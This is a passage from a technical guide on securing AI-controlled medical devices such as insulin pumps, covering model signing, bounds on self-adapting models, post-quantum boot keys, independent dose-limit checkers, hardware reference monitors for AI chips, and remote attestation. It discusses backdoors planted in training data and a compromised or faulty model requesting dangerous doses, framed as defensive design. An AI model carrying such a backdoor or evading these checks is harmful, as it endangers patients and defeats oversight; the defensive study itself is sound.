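The pump checks both signatures, hashes the three files and compares the hashes with the list. If anything differs, it rejects the whole set. Uptane, a version of TUF for cars, also ties the instructions to the serial number of each control unit. Device makers don't have to invent the format, because wolfBoot, a bootloader its developers presented at the open-source conference FOSDEM, already supports several keys and a manifest header with custom fields.

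The model's hash has to cover everything that affects its output, including unit settings as well as weights. Glucose meters report in either mg/dL or mmol/L, which differ by a factor of 18, so a pump with the correct weights but the wrong unit setting would misread every value. The pump should also hash the copy of the model in working memory that it is about to run. If it hashes the copy in flash and then reads the file again, an attacker with access to the flash chip can switch files between the two reads. Hashing a one-megabyte model takes only a little over a second at the main processor's hashing speed in the five-chip comparison.

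A valid signature shows who approved a model but doesn't show that the model is clinically sound. If the training data included too few children, or someone planted misleading examples in it, the weights are already faulty when the clinical lead signs them, and secure boot will then prevent anyone else from correcting them. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi list such hidden backdoors among the threats to models on small devices. A second signature helps only if the second signer looks at different evidence. The manifest could include the hash of the clinical test report, so that an investigator can later establish which report the signers had.

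### A model that adapts to its patient

If the controller adjusts itself to its user, its hash changes and the manufacturer cannot sign each new state. Asokan and colleagues note that secure boot is similarly ill-suited to ordinary settings that someone else chooses later, because it relies on the manufacturer's signature. The designer has to separate the parts of the model that change from those that stay fixed.

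| Part | Protection |
|---|---|
| Code that does the adapting | The manufacturer signs it |
| Base weights | The manufacturer signs them |
| Permitted range and daily change for each adapted value | The manufacturer signs them, with clinical approval |
| Today's adapted values | The pump authenticates them with its own key and checks them against the range |

For example, an insulin pump's model might adapt one number, the amount by which a unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose. The manufacturer might start it at 50 mg/dL, allow 25 to 100, and limit the change to 5% a day. If the value is now 46, the pump stores it with a counter reading and a MAC. At the next start, the pump recomputes the MAC, compares the stored reading with the counter in the secure element, and confirms that 46 is within the range.

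The counter is needed because an old value also has a valid MAC. Without the counter, someone who copied the pump's memory six months ago could write that copy back, even though the patient's needs may have changed since. Arm lists protection against this kind of replay as a basic property of secure storage, along with secrecy and integrity.

The MAC shows only that this pump wrote the value. Malicious software that can send commands to the secure element can get a MAC for any value, and false sensor readings can push the value in the wrong direction while every check passes. The signed range limits the damage. With glucose 50 mg/dL above target, the pump calculates a correction of 1 unit if the value is 50 and 2 units if it is 25, so the worst permitted value doubles the dose. At 5% a day, the value takes 14 days to fall from 50 to 25, which gives somebody a chance to notice.

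Range limits work much less well for a neural network that adapts thousands of weights, because every weight can be within its range while the combination does something nobody has tested. A safer design freezes the network and adapts only a few numbers that a clinician can interpret. If the weights have to change, the pump could first run the new ones on a signed set of test cases and adopt them only if every proposed dose falls within the approved bounds. This test catches gross errors but probably misses faults that affect only situations outside the test set. Manufacturers can also agree with regulators in advance on which changes a model may make.

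Returning to the base weights after a failed check can be unsafe. If the patient's true value is 80, a pump that goes back to 50 will give corrections 60% larger than the patient needs. The pump should keep the last adapted state that passed, and use the base values only if that state also fails.

### A verification key that outlasts the device

The manufacturer cannot replace the public key in the boot ROM or the code that uses it. Gogulamudi puts the support commitment for medical devices at 10 to 15 years. If a device goes on sale in 2029, sells for five years and has ten years of support after the last sale, its boot key must stay secure until 2044.

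An elliptic-curve key may not stay secure that long. An attacker with a large quantum computer could compute the private key from the public one and sign a bootloader that every pump of that model would accept. Nobody has built such a computer, but according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), NIST's final transition report, published in October 2026, deprecates the vulnerable algorithms after 2030 and disallows them after 2035, nine years before the device in the example retires.

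In a 2024 draft of its transition report, NIST singled out code signing for an early move to quantum-resistant signatures. Where nobody can update the code that checks signatures, it advised designing the device to require quantum-resistant signatures from the start, if the device might still be in use when quantum computers can break current ones. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) also calls the change urgent for firmware, because it stays in use for a long time and is hard to update. Other signatures are normally less urgent than encryption, because a forged signature is useful only while devices still accept that kind of signature, whereas an attacker can record encrypted data today and decrypt it in 2040.

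The deadline may be closer than any of these dates. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December 2026, three US government bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithm. The accompanying guidance tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, and it doesn't flag RSA. Valsorda (2026) infers from this guidance, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. This is only an inference, though a plausible one from a respected cryptography engineer. If it is right, the weakness affects both boot keys and the device keys in many secure elements, and exploiting it doesn't require a quantum computer.

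### Hash-based and lattice-based signatures

Hash-based signatures rely only on a hash function, which secure boot needs anyway. To sign one bit, the signer picks two random numbers, x₀ and x₁, and publishes their hashes. The signer then reveals x₀ to sign a 0 or x₁ to sign a 1, and anyone can check the revealed number by hashing it. To sign a whole message hash, the signer repeats this for each bit. Each set of numbers can safely sign only one message, because a second signature would reveal more of the numbers and let an attacker combine the two to forge another.

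Practical schemes such as LMS and XMSS use a more compact version and combine thousands of one-time keys in a tree of hashes, with the top hash as the public key. The signer must track which one-time keys it has used, so NIST does not intend these schemes for general use. Restoring a signing server from yesterday's backup could cause it to reuse a key. SLH-DSA doesn't require this tracking, but its signatures are much larger.

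ML-DSA, the general-purpose standard, relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems that involve finding short distances in these grids appear to be hard even for quantum computers. *Adapting Constrained Devices for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Reddy, Wing and colleagues, 2026) gives sizes for all four; the ECDSA row is for comparison.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Main drawback |
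|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, 256-bit | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | A large quantum computer would break it |
| LMS, tree height 15 | 48 bytes | 2,004 bytes | Must never reuse a one-time key; 32,768 signatures in all |
| XMSS, tree height 10 | 48 bytes | 1,492 bytes | Must never reuse a one-time key; 1,024 signatures in all |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | Large signatures |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | Depends on a newer mathematical assumption |

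The signature sizes in the table matter little for firmware, since even the SLH-DSA signature adds under 1% to a one-megabyte model. The number of signatures could matter more. Signing five files a month for 15 years takes 900 signatures, which nearly uses up the small XMSS key. Memory mainly constrains devices that create signatures. Signing with the largest version of ML-DSA takes about 79 KB of working memory, or 12 KB with a slower method, while the secure elements described earlier have less than 15 KB. Checking a signature takes less memory, and secure boot only checks signatures.

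### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that its unreleased AI models had found. The main one is a quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices, the kind of lattice ML-DSA uses. Their extra algebraic regularity makes keys smaller but, as the new result shows, also gives an attacker something to exploit.

The speed-up appears only as one parameter, the degree n, becomes very large. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that the standards fix the degree at 1,024 or less, and ML-DSA uses 256 at every security level. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking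 the smallest version of ML-DSA. The older attacks need much less computation and are already impractical. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems that runs on ordinary computers.

CIRG expects the new attack to improve but does not know whether improvements will ever affect the standards. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems that allow a scheme to be replaced quickly. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their transition. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observes that NIST's statement of confidence appears to cover the published lattice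 work but not the undisclosed discoveries.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that is outside the standards and that no production system used. The attack is a reason to avoid fixing any lattice scheme permanently in silicon, although it isn't direct evidence against ML-DSA, which has a different design.

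CIRG's advice to keep schemes replaceable can't be followed in a boot ROM, so the ROM should contain the signature scheme that relies on the fewest assumptions. For a pump whose design starts now, that means LMS or SLH-DSA. The US National Security Agency's rules for its most sensitive systems also name LMS and XMSS as the near-term choice for firmware, according to Encryption Consulting's *Establishing a Firmware Signing Framework for CRA Compliance*. LMS is the better fit if the manufacturer can run a signing process that never loses track of which one-time keys it has used, and SLH-DSA is better if it can't. The bootloader and later stages can use ML-DSA at its highest security level, because an update can replace the scheme there.

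During the transition, a manufacturer may want two signatures on each file, one old and one new. The pump has to require both, because if it accepted either one alone, an attacker would need to forge only the weaker signature.

If a pump already on sale has only a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in its boot ROM, the manufacturer can't add a new key there. It can still issue a bootloader that requires a post-quantum signature on everything it loads and on any later bootloader update. If an attacker learns to forge the elliptic-curve signatures, this bootloader will block forged updates sent through the normal route. An attacker who can write directly to the pump's memory, by opening the case or exploiting another flaw, could still install a forged bootloader, because the boot ROM checks only the elliptic-curve signature.

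## Can safety limits hold if the AI or its processor is compromised?

An attacker who exploits a flaw in the approved radio code can take over the main processor after secure boot has finished. The attacker can then delete a dose limit inside the dosing application. The limit holds only if a separate checker controls the motor and the main processor cannot change that checker.

### The reference monitor

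Security engineers call such a checker a reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the idea for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The monitor compares each request with a list of what the user may do. It must be tamper-proof, check every request, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. A Honeywell operating system of the time met none of these requirements. It suspended its memory checks whenever it ran in privileged mode, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and several teams had already broken into it.

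The pump's motor must take commands only from the checker, so that every request is checked. This includes priming, service tests and manual doses as well as automatic doses. Manual doses are the most likely gap. A patient who eats a large meal may need 8 units at once, far more than the model is allowed to give. If software could lift the limits by labelling a dose as manual, an attacker would label every dose that way. The pump therefore needs a button wired directly to the checker, with each press adding one unit.

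To be tamper-proof, the checker has to protect its data as well as its code. It must itself verify the signature on the limits table, since a compromised main processor could report that any table had passed. It also needs its own clock, because otherwise the main processor could move the time forward by an hour and get a new hourly allowance.

The checker can easily be kept small, because comparing a dose with two limits takes a few lines of code, while full dosing algorithms are much longer. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) built *GlucOS*, an insulin delivery system designed around an untrusted machine-learning model. They counted 1,192 lines and 90 branches in the core dosing function of OpenAPS, a do-it-yourself system, then rewrote that function in 25 lines and proved it correct. Their proofs also exposed nine bugs elsewhere, in seemingly minor code such as user settings,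 so a pump maker should verify the code that loads the limits as carefully as the check itself.

### Where to put the checker

A fixed limit needs only a record of recent doses, but a limit that varies with the patient's glucose also needs trustworthy sensor readings.

| Place | Speed | Independence | Access to sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure element | Slow, but fast enough for a dose every five minutes | Separate chip with strong physical protection, but it usually can't observe the motor | Usually only what the main processor passes on |
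| TEE | Fast | Shares a chip, and often power and a clock, with the software it checks | Good, if the hardware reserves the sensor connection for the TEE |
| Separate safety processor | Fast | Own memory and clock; usually weaker physical protection than a secure element | Good for the motor; glucose needs its own connection |

Speed matters more in a nerve stimulator, which has less than 8 milliseconds between pulses at 130 pulses a second, a common rate for deep brain stimulation. The fastest secure element in the five-chip comparison needs 49 milliseconds for a signature, so it could approve a change of settings but not sign each pulse. The circuit that produces the pulses therefore has to enforce the limit on electrical current.

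For an insulin pump, a separate safety processor looks like the best choice because it can control the motor directly. In *Designing a Wearable Drug Delivery Pump*, Hassan (2026) recommends one for high-risk delivery functions, with its own clock, its own measurement of the motor or the flow, and a wire that can disable the motor. Hassan also warns that a second processor uses power and board space and needs more testing, so the risk analysis has to justify it.

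In the example pump, the motor controller is the safety processor. It could still use the secure element to store keys, and a TEE could run a more elaborate check on the main processor. But neither should be able to override the motor controller's limits.

### One dose, step by step

Suppose the pump has delivered 1.9 units in the past hour and the model proposes 0.4 units at 14:35.

1. The motor controller sends the main processor a new nonce.
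2. The main processor returns the proposed dose and the nonce, with a MAC that the secure element computed using a key the motor controller also holds.
3. The motor controller checks the MAC, and confirms that the nonce is the latest one and less than 30 seconds old. It then discards the nonce.
4. It tests the dose d against both limits, where S is the amount delivered in the past 60 minutes: d ≤ 0.5 and S + d ≤ 3. Here 0.4 is below 0.5, and 1.9 + 0.4 = 2.3 is below 3.
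5. It adds the dose to its permanent record, runs the motor, and measures how far the motor turned.

The MAC stops someone who has attached a wire to the motor controller's input, but malware on the main processor can get a valid MAC for any dose from the secure element. Only the limits in step 4 restrict that malware.

The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old command. A dose that suited a glucose level of 220 mg/dL at 14:35 could be dangerous at 16:00, when the level might be 90. The nonce also protects against duplicates. Venugopalan and colleagues give the example of faulty driver software that sends a 3-unit command twice, so the patient receives 6 units. In the example pump, the motor controller would reject the second copy because its nonce had already been used.

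If the motor controller in step 5 kept its record only in working memory, an attacker who could restart it would get another 3 units each time. If it ran the motor before updating the record, cutting the power at the right moment would hide a dose. Updating the record first means that a power failure can make the pump count insulin it never delivered, which is usually the safer mistake.

### What the limits allow an attacker to do

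If an attacker controls the main processor and requests 0.5 units at every step, the motor controller allows six doses, then rejects every request until the first dose is an hour old. The pump therefore delivers the 72 units a day calculated earlier, half of what the attacker requested.

That result depends on counting doses over a rolling hour. If the count reset on the hour, the attacker could deliver six doses from 13:30 to 13:55 and six more from 14:00 to 14:25, for a total of 6 units in under an hour.

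The limits prevent the worst attack, which is to empty the reservoir into the patient at once. Emptying a 200-unit reservoir would take nearly three days. But the pump could still deliver 24 units during eight hours of sleep, which could kill many patients. A daily limit of 50 units would not help overnight, because the pump would take more than 16 hours to reach it at that rate.

A tighter hourly limit would reduce the danger, but it would block some doses that patients need. GlucOS avoids part of this trade-off by making the limit depend on the patient's condition. A simple, trusted algorithm calculates a dose from the current glucose reading and the insulin already delivered. The machine-learning model may deliver at most three hours' worth of background insulin more than that algorithm would. Background insulin is the steady amount a person needs without eating, so for a patient who needs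 1 unit an hour, the allowance is 3 units. As glucose falls, the trusted algorithm lowers its dose, which lowers the total the model can deliver, whereas the fixed limit would still allow 3 units every hour.

Venugopalan and colleagues tested this on 21 simulated patients with a model that gave ten times the right dose. Without the check, the patients' glucose was dangerously low the whole time. With it, they spent 78.22% of the time in the target range, compared with 88.44% under correct dosing. When models worked properly, the check reduced simulated adults' time in range only slightly, from 93.49% to 92.88%. The check took 19 milliseconds of a 4.3-second dosing cycle.

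These results are encouraging, but the tests used extreme errors, and a subtler attack might be more likely to succeed. Only one person used the full system for insulin delivery. GlucOS also runs as a phone app and trusts the phone's operating system, so an attacker who controlled the phone could remove the check. A pump could run the trusted algorithm on its motor controller instead, if the glucose sensor sent authenticated readings that the main processor couldn't alter.

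### GAROTA: trusted code that malware cannot block

Malware may also never run a checker that sits on the main processor. Most roots of trust for small devices can prove afterwards that some code ran, but they can't stop malware from ignoring the request to run it. In *GAROTA*, Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik (2021) designed hardware that makes a chosen piece of trusted code run even when an attacker controls all the other software.

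The design relies on interrupts, signals that make a processor stop its current work and jump to another piece of code. The manufacturer chooses a trigger, such as a timer or a voltage on a pin, and links its interrupt to the trusted code. A small circuit beside the processor watches the address of each instruction and every write to memory. It resets the chip if any of these things happens:

- untrusted software tries to change the program memory or the trigger's settings
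- untrusted software tries to switch off interrupts
- the processor enters the trusted code anywhere except at its first instruction, or leaves before its last
- an interrupt or a direct memory transfer occurs while the trusted code is running

After a reset, the trusted code runs immediately after the chip's protected start-up code. Interrupts and direct memory transfers are off at that point, so malware can't interfere again. Attacking the trusted code therefore only makes it start over.

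Aliaj and colleagues stated the main guarantee in temporal logic, a notation for how a system behaves over time:

G(trigger → F(PC = TCB_min))

G means "at all times" and F means "at some later point". PC is the address of the current instruction, and TCB_min is the address of the trusted code's first instruction. The formula therefore requires the trusted code to start eventually after every trigger, but it doesn't set a deadline.

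The proof of this guarantee has two steps. First, a model checker, which explores every possible state of a design, verified each part of the circuit. Then a computer-checked proof showed that the parts together give the guarantee, provided the processor itself works as specified. Checking seven properties took 3.1 seconds on a desktop computer.

The researchers built three examples. One is a temperature sensor that sounds an alarm when the reading passes a threshold, and malware can't silence the alarm. Another runs a safety task at regular intervals. The third inspects every incoming network message and restarts the device when it receives a reset command. It doesn't authenticate the command, though the paper says a real device should.

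The extra circuit added only 42 look-up tables (the basic logic blocks of a programmable chip), or 2.3%, and 33 registers, or 4.8%, to an MSP430, a simple 16-bit processor. It also reserved 2 KB of memory for the trusted code, and the researchers measured no slowdown. Cider and Lazarus, earlier designs with a similar aim, relied on timers alone and needed more hardware. Cider used an additional microcontroller, and Lazarus used Arm's TrustZone, a kind of TEE.

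GAROTA would suit an implant with no room for a second processor, but it doesn't limit doses by itself. Its rules protect the program memory and the trigger but not the pins that drive a motor, so malware could still run the motor between checks. A single-chip pump would need another hardware rule that lets only the trusted code operate those pins. GAROTA also doesn't cover physical attacks, jammed networks or bugs in the trusted code.

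### The same idea for AI chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reference monitor, called flexHEG, for the chips that train and run large AI models. Each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that can check how the chip is used. The design is meant to let companies and governments prove claims about their AI development, such as how much computation went into a model, without revealing the model. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping a training run that exceeds an agreed size.

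The closest match to the pump's motor controller is the interlock described in *Part II* of the same series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). It occupies the only path for data and instructions into the AI chip, so it can check or block them without trusting the chip. The volume of data makes this harder than in the pump, whose checker handles 288 proposals a day. An Nvidia H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all that traffic would take about 11% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting only the traffic to the wider network would take about 0.5%, which is one reason they favour putting the interlock in the network card.

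*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks throughout the chip. An attacker would then have to defeat many blocks instead of one checkpoint, but the chip's designer would have to build them in from the start.

Most of flexHEG has not been built. One prototype measures an AI chip's power use, but the 2025 papers list the guarantee processor, the software that would check workloads, and ways to make existing chips show tampering as future work. The enclosure also has to let up to 1,200 watts of heat escape. Petrie and Aarne set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, using parts that fit existing chips. They estimated that a version built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware in leading AI development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still treats flexHEG as a proposal.

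Under one of its rules, the guarantee processor could block an AI chip whose owner hadn't installed an update for three months. That rule would be a bad fit for medicine, since a pump that stopped because of a missed update would endanger its user.

### False readings, wrong limits and too little insulin

If the sensor reports 250 mg/dL when the true level is 90, a fixed limit still holds because it depends only on past doses. A limit like the one in GlucOS depends on the reading, so the false value would raise the limit when it should be lowered.

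The usual reply is to add an independent source of information. Petrie and Aarne argue that an attacker facing several independent measurements on an AI chip has to falsify all of them. A pump could compare its glucose sensor's readings with those from a second sensor, or prompt the patient for a finger-prick test before a long run of large doses. Two sensors of the same model may share a flaw, though, and many patients wouldn't want to wear both. Measuring the motor's movement, as Hassan recommends, confirms how much insulin the pump delivered but not whether the patient needed it.

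GlucOS also compares the change in glucose with the change predicted from the insulin delivered. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than predicted, it stops the insulin, and after two hours it hands control to the user. Over 90 days, one user's readings crossed this threshold 9% of the time, though never for more than 65 minutes at a time. In the week the researchers examined closely, exercise explained all the longer episodes. This check would miss a sensor stuck at 250 mg/dL, because glucose would appear to fall too slowly. A pump maker would have to add a test for glucose falling more slowly than predicted.

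The limits themselves may also be wrong. Signatures and version counters keep out forged and outdated limit tables, but not a new table with a mistake in it. Mechanical stops offer some protection because software can't change them. For example, insulin could pass through a small chamber that holds 0.5 units, with a valve that never connects the reservoir directly to the patient. That would cap the dose per stroke of the pump whatever the table allowed, and the motor's top speed would cap the stroke rate. But the manufacturer has to size these parts for the largest dose any user needs, so they give a small child little protection.

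The most serious objection is that an upper limit on insulin doesn't prevent underdosing. A compromised controller can request zero insulin at every step, and the motor controller will accept each request. Venugopalan and colleagues note that too much insulin can kill in hours and too little in days. People therefore have more time to notice underdosing, but only if the pump alerts them, so the motor controller needs an alarm that the main processor can't silence.

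The motor controller could also enforce a minimum, such as a preset background rate. FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022), which covers pumps that accept commands from outside dosing systems, gives a safe preset rate as an example response to lost communication. *Security, extensibility, and redundancy in the Metabolic Operating System* (2024) describes a similar use of safe defaults in an insulin pump. A failed connection is easy to detect, but a request for zero insulin is harder to judge because it may be correct when a patient's glucose is low. A minimum that ignored glucose could cause the overdose the upper limit is meant to prevent.

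GlucOS limits how far the model's insulin dose can fall below the trusted algorithm's dose, as well as how far it can rise above it. In simulation, this protected patients from a model that gave too little insulin about as well as from one that gave too much. For the example pump, it is probably best for the motor controller to enforce both a fixed ceiling that holds whatever the sensor reports and a narrower range around a simple trusted algorithm's dose while the sensor readings pass their checks.

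## How can a hospital or manufacturer check a device from a distance?

The motor controller's limits hold even when malware takes over the main processor, but they don't alert anyone. If the hospital's server queries the pump for its software version, the malware can send back the approved version number. Remote attestation replaces that reply with signed measurements of the software from a part of the pump that the malware can't alter.

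### Who does what

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual vocabulary for remote attestation. It is an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier evaluates the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. An endorser vouches for the attester's hardware and keys, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements that a healthy device should produce.

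| Party | Role | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Example pump | Attester | Signed measurements of its software, model and limits |
| Pump manufacturer | Endorser, reference value provider and usually verifier | A certificate for each pump's key, the expected hashes, and a verdict |
| Model supplier | Reference value provider | The hash of each model it has released |
| Hospital | Relying party | Its own rule for acting on a verdict |
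| Regulator | None in the RFC, but it could be another relying party | Questions such as how many pumps still run a recalled version |

The hospital's rule for responding to attestation results can differ from the manufacturer's. For example, a hospital might accept dose records from a pump with outdated software but refuse to send it new settings. The hospital does need some rule, because, as *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM specification, points out, attestation has no effect on security if the verifier only logs the results where nobody looks.

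The parties can swap roles, so the pump could be the relying party and require evidence from a clinician's programmer before accepting its commands. Birkholz and colleagues also describe a manufacturer that protects an encrypted machine-learning model from copying by releasing the key only to devices that pass the check. That use needs care in a pump, because a failed check would leave the patient without a controller.

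### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a patient comes to the clinic and the hospital wants to check the pump before sending it new settings.

1. The verifier sends the pump a new random nonce.
2. The pump collects its measurements: the value of the protected register from measured boot, and a log of the individual hashes that went into it.
3. The secure element signs the register value together with the nonce. The pump returns the signature, the log and its certificate.
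4. The verifier checks that the manufacturer issued the certificate, that the signature is valid, and that the nonce is the one it just sent.
5. It recalculates the register value from the log. If the result matches the signed value, nobody has removed, changed or reordered an entry.
6. It compares each hash in the log with the reference values, here those for application 7, model 12 and limits table 5.
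7. It signs a verdict, and the hospital's server decides whether to send the settings.

In step 3, the secure element must hold the register itself and build the report from it. If it signed any hash the main processor sent, malware could submit the register value of a healthy pump and get a valid signature. TPMs prevent this with attestation keys that sign only data the TPM assembled internally.

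Step 4 depends on what the certificate covers. Dave, Wiseman and Safford (2021) argue that checking only the attestation key can miss counterfeit hardware. The verifier in *SEDAT*, their TPM-based attestation system, therefore also checks certificates from the makers of the TPM and the device, which link the TPM to the device.

The pump's motor controller has its own software and limits, so it needs to supply evidence too. In the RFC's terms, the pump is a composite device, in which one part gathers the others' evidence and passes it on. The motor controller should authenticate its measurements with a key that the secure element doesn't hold. Otherwise, malware on the main processor could use the secure element to compute a MAC on false measurements of the motor controller.

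### Why the order of loading matters

In TPM terms, the protected register is a platform configuration register (PCR), and the measured-boot formula reads:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

A toy hash shows the effect of order. Let H join a pair of two-digit numbers and keep the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00. The measurement is 12 for the pump's memory-protection settings and 34 for its radio software.

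| Order | After the first measurement | After the second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Protection, then radio | 0012 leaves 12 | 1234 leaves 70 |
| Radio, then protection | 0034 leaves 34 | 3412 leaves 17 |

The pump loaded the same two files both times but in a different order, so the final values differ. The order matters because radio software that starts before the memory protection could alter memory that the protection should have guarded. An unordered list of file hashes would be the same in both cases.

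With the toy hash, malware that loaded first could hide by finding an extra number that brings the register back to 70, but nobody knows a feasible way to do this with a 256-bit hash.

### How the verdict reaches the hospital

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to check a device remotely, which they compare to a passport and a background check. In the passport model, the pump sends evidence to the manufacturer's server, receives a signed result, and shows it to the hospital later. In the background-check model, the pump sends the evidence to the hospital, which forwards it to the manufacturer and waits for the result.

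The passport model suits a pump that connects only at night, because the hospital can check the verdict even if the manufacturer's server is down. But the verdict may be a day old, so it needs an expiry time. A background check gives a fresh verdict, but the manufacturer learns which hospital the patient is visiting and when. A hospital could avoid that by running its own verifier with the manufacturer's reference values.

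A new verdict may be based on old measurements. The nonce shows that the pump signed the report after receiving the request, but not when it took the measurements. If the pump last restarted three months ago, it signs today's nonce together with hashes from that restart. The start-up register doesn't show whether malware has changed the program in memory since then.

### Recording start-up or measuring memory

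A TPM has this limitation because it records only what other components report to it, mostly at start-up. DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, also covers start-up but doesn't need a separate security chip. The boot ROM reads a secret that is unique to the chip, hashes the first replaceable program (in the example pump, the bootloader), and calculates

CDI = HMAC(device secret, H(first program))

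where HMAC is a common kind of MAC and CDI stands for compound device identifier. The boot ROM then locks the secret until the next reset. The first program derives the pump's key pair from the CDI, then makes and certifies another key for the next stage, based on that stage's hash. If someone changes the bootloader, the pump computes a different CDI and can no longer produce its old key. A genuine bootloader update has the same effect, so the manufacturer then has to certify a new key. It helps to keep the first program small and change it rarely.

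Hybrid designs for small microcontrollers measure program memory whenever a request arrives. They do the cryptography in software and add a small circuit to protect it. SMART was the first of these designs for low-end chips. VRASED, which De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, developed, keeps both the attestation program and its key K in read-only memory. On request, the program computes

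response = HMAC(KDF(K, nonce), memory)

As in GAROTA, a circuit monitors the processor and resets it after any violation. Here, a violation occurs when other software tries to read K, or when something interrupts the attestation program or jumps into the middle of it.

| Design | What a report shows | Extra hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Which software loaded at start-up, and in what order | A separate chip | 341 ms for one RSA signature on an Infineon chip |
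| DICE | Which software loaded at start-up | A device secret that the boot ROM can lock | A hash and a key derivation per stage, plus a signature per report |
| SMART | What is in memory at the time of the request | Slightly less than VRASED | 1.15 s for 4 KB |
| VRASED | The same | 6.6% more look-up tables, 5.4% more registers, 4.5 KB of read-only memory and 2.3 KB of reserved working memory | 0.45 s for 4 KB |
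| SANCUS | The same | 12 times VRASED's extra look-up tables and 22 times its extra registers | 0.16 s for 4 KB |

The times for the last three designs are published cycle counts converted to seconds at 8 MHz. SANCUS is fastest because it does the whole calculation in hardware. The three designs also use different MAC functions, so architecture alone doesn't explain the differences in time.

VRASED's main advantage is its proof. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues used a model checker to verify the circuit and combined the result with an already verified HMAC program. While doing this, they found that SMART's design did not account for the short delay before a command to disable interrupts takes effect. An attacker who triggers an interrupt during that delay could obtain the key. VRASED also blocks direct memory transfers during attestation, which SMART does not.

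VRASED's proof doesn't cover physical attacks, and it assumes that the compiler and processor work as specified. Because VRASED's reports carry a MAC rather than a signature, anyone who steals the keys from the verifier's server can forge reports that a device is healthy.

### Measuring memory without interrupting treatment

VRASED can't allow interruptions while it measures memory. Otherwise, malware in the second half of memory could move to the first half once that half had been measured. But blocking interruptions also stops the device's normal work during the measurement, which takes 1.8 seconds for 16 KB. An insulin pump can easily do this between doses, but a nerve stimulator that used the same processor to time its pulses would miss 234 of them at 130 pulses a second.

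A design called SMARM allows interruptions by measuring blocks of memory in a secret, random order. Suppose there are n blocks and the malware fits into one. Its best strategy is to move to a random block after each measurement. It then avoids the next measurement with probability 1 − 1/n, and all n measurements with probability

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

One pass therefore misses the malware 37% of the time. The probability that seven passes all miss it is about 0.37⁷, or less than 0.1%.

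SMARM needs a protected place to keep the order in which it checks memory blocks secret. *SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026) uses TrustZone-M, a trusted execution environment that many commercial microcontrollers already include. On a 110 MHz processor with 1,024-byte blocks, one pass took 490 milliseconds, so seven passes would take about 3.4 seconds. A task that repeated 10 to 1,000 times a second kept close to its normal rate throughout. With 4,096-byte blocks, each uninterruptible step was longer, and the task ran at only about 30% of its normal rate.

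Smaller blocks interrupt the device less but need more protected memory to store the order in which they are measured, from 576 bytes for 1,024-byte blocks to 13 KB for 64-byte blocks. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon propose two variants, one of which stores a single bit per block to show whether it has been measured and picks the next block at random from those not yet measured. With 1,024-byte blocks, this variant raised the time for a pass only from 490 to 526 milliseconds.

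For the example pump, TrustZone-M looks more practical than VRASED because the manufacturer can buy a chip that has it. VRASED requires changes to the processor, and its developers tested it on a programmable chip. The SMARM+ figures come from a development board that ran one real-time task. Neither experiment used a medical device, so a manufacturer would still have to measure how attestation affects its dosing software, radio and alarms.

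### The gap between checks

Suppose that malware enters the pump at a random moment, stays for ten minutes and then erases itself, while the pump measures its memory once an hour. A measurement falls within the ten minutes with probability

10 / 60 = 1/6

so five out of six such visits go undetected. If the malware returns six times at random, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67%.

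Attackers can time malware to avoid the pump's measurements. If the pump measures itself exactly on the hour, malware can run from 14:05 to 14:15 every day without being measured. If it measures itself only on request, malware can erase itself when a request arrives. Ten minutes is also long enough to change a setting that keeps affecting doses after the malware is gone, so the report should cover the pump's settings as well as its programs.

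### Scheduled self-measurement

ERASMUS makes the device measure itself on a schedule, whether or not anyone asks. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, define the record at time t as

M_t = (t, H(memory), MAC_K(t, H(memory)))

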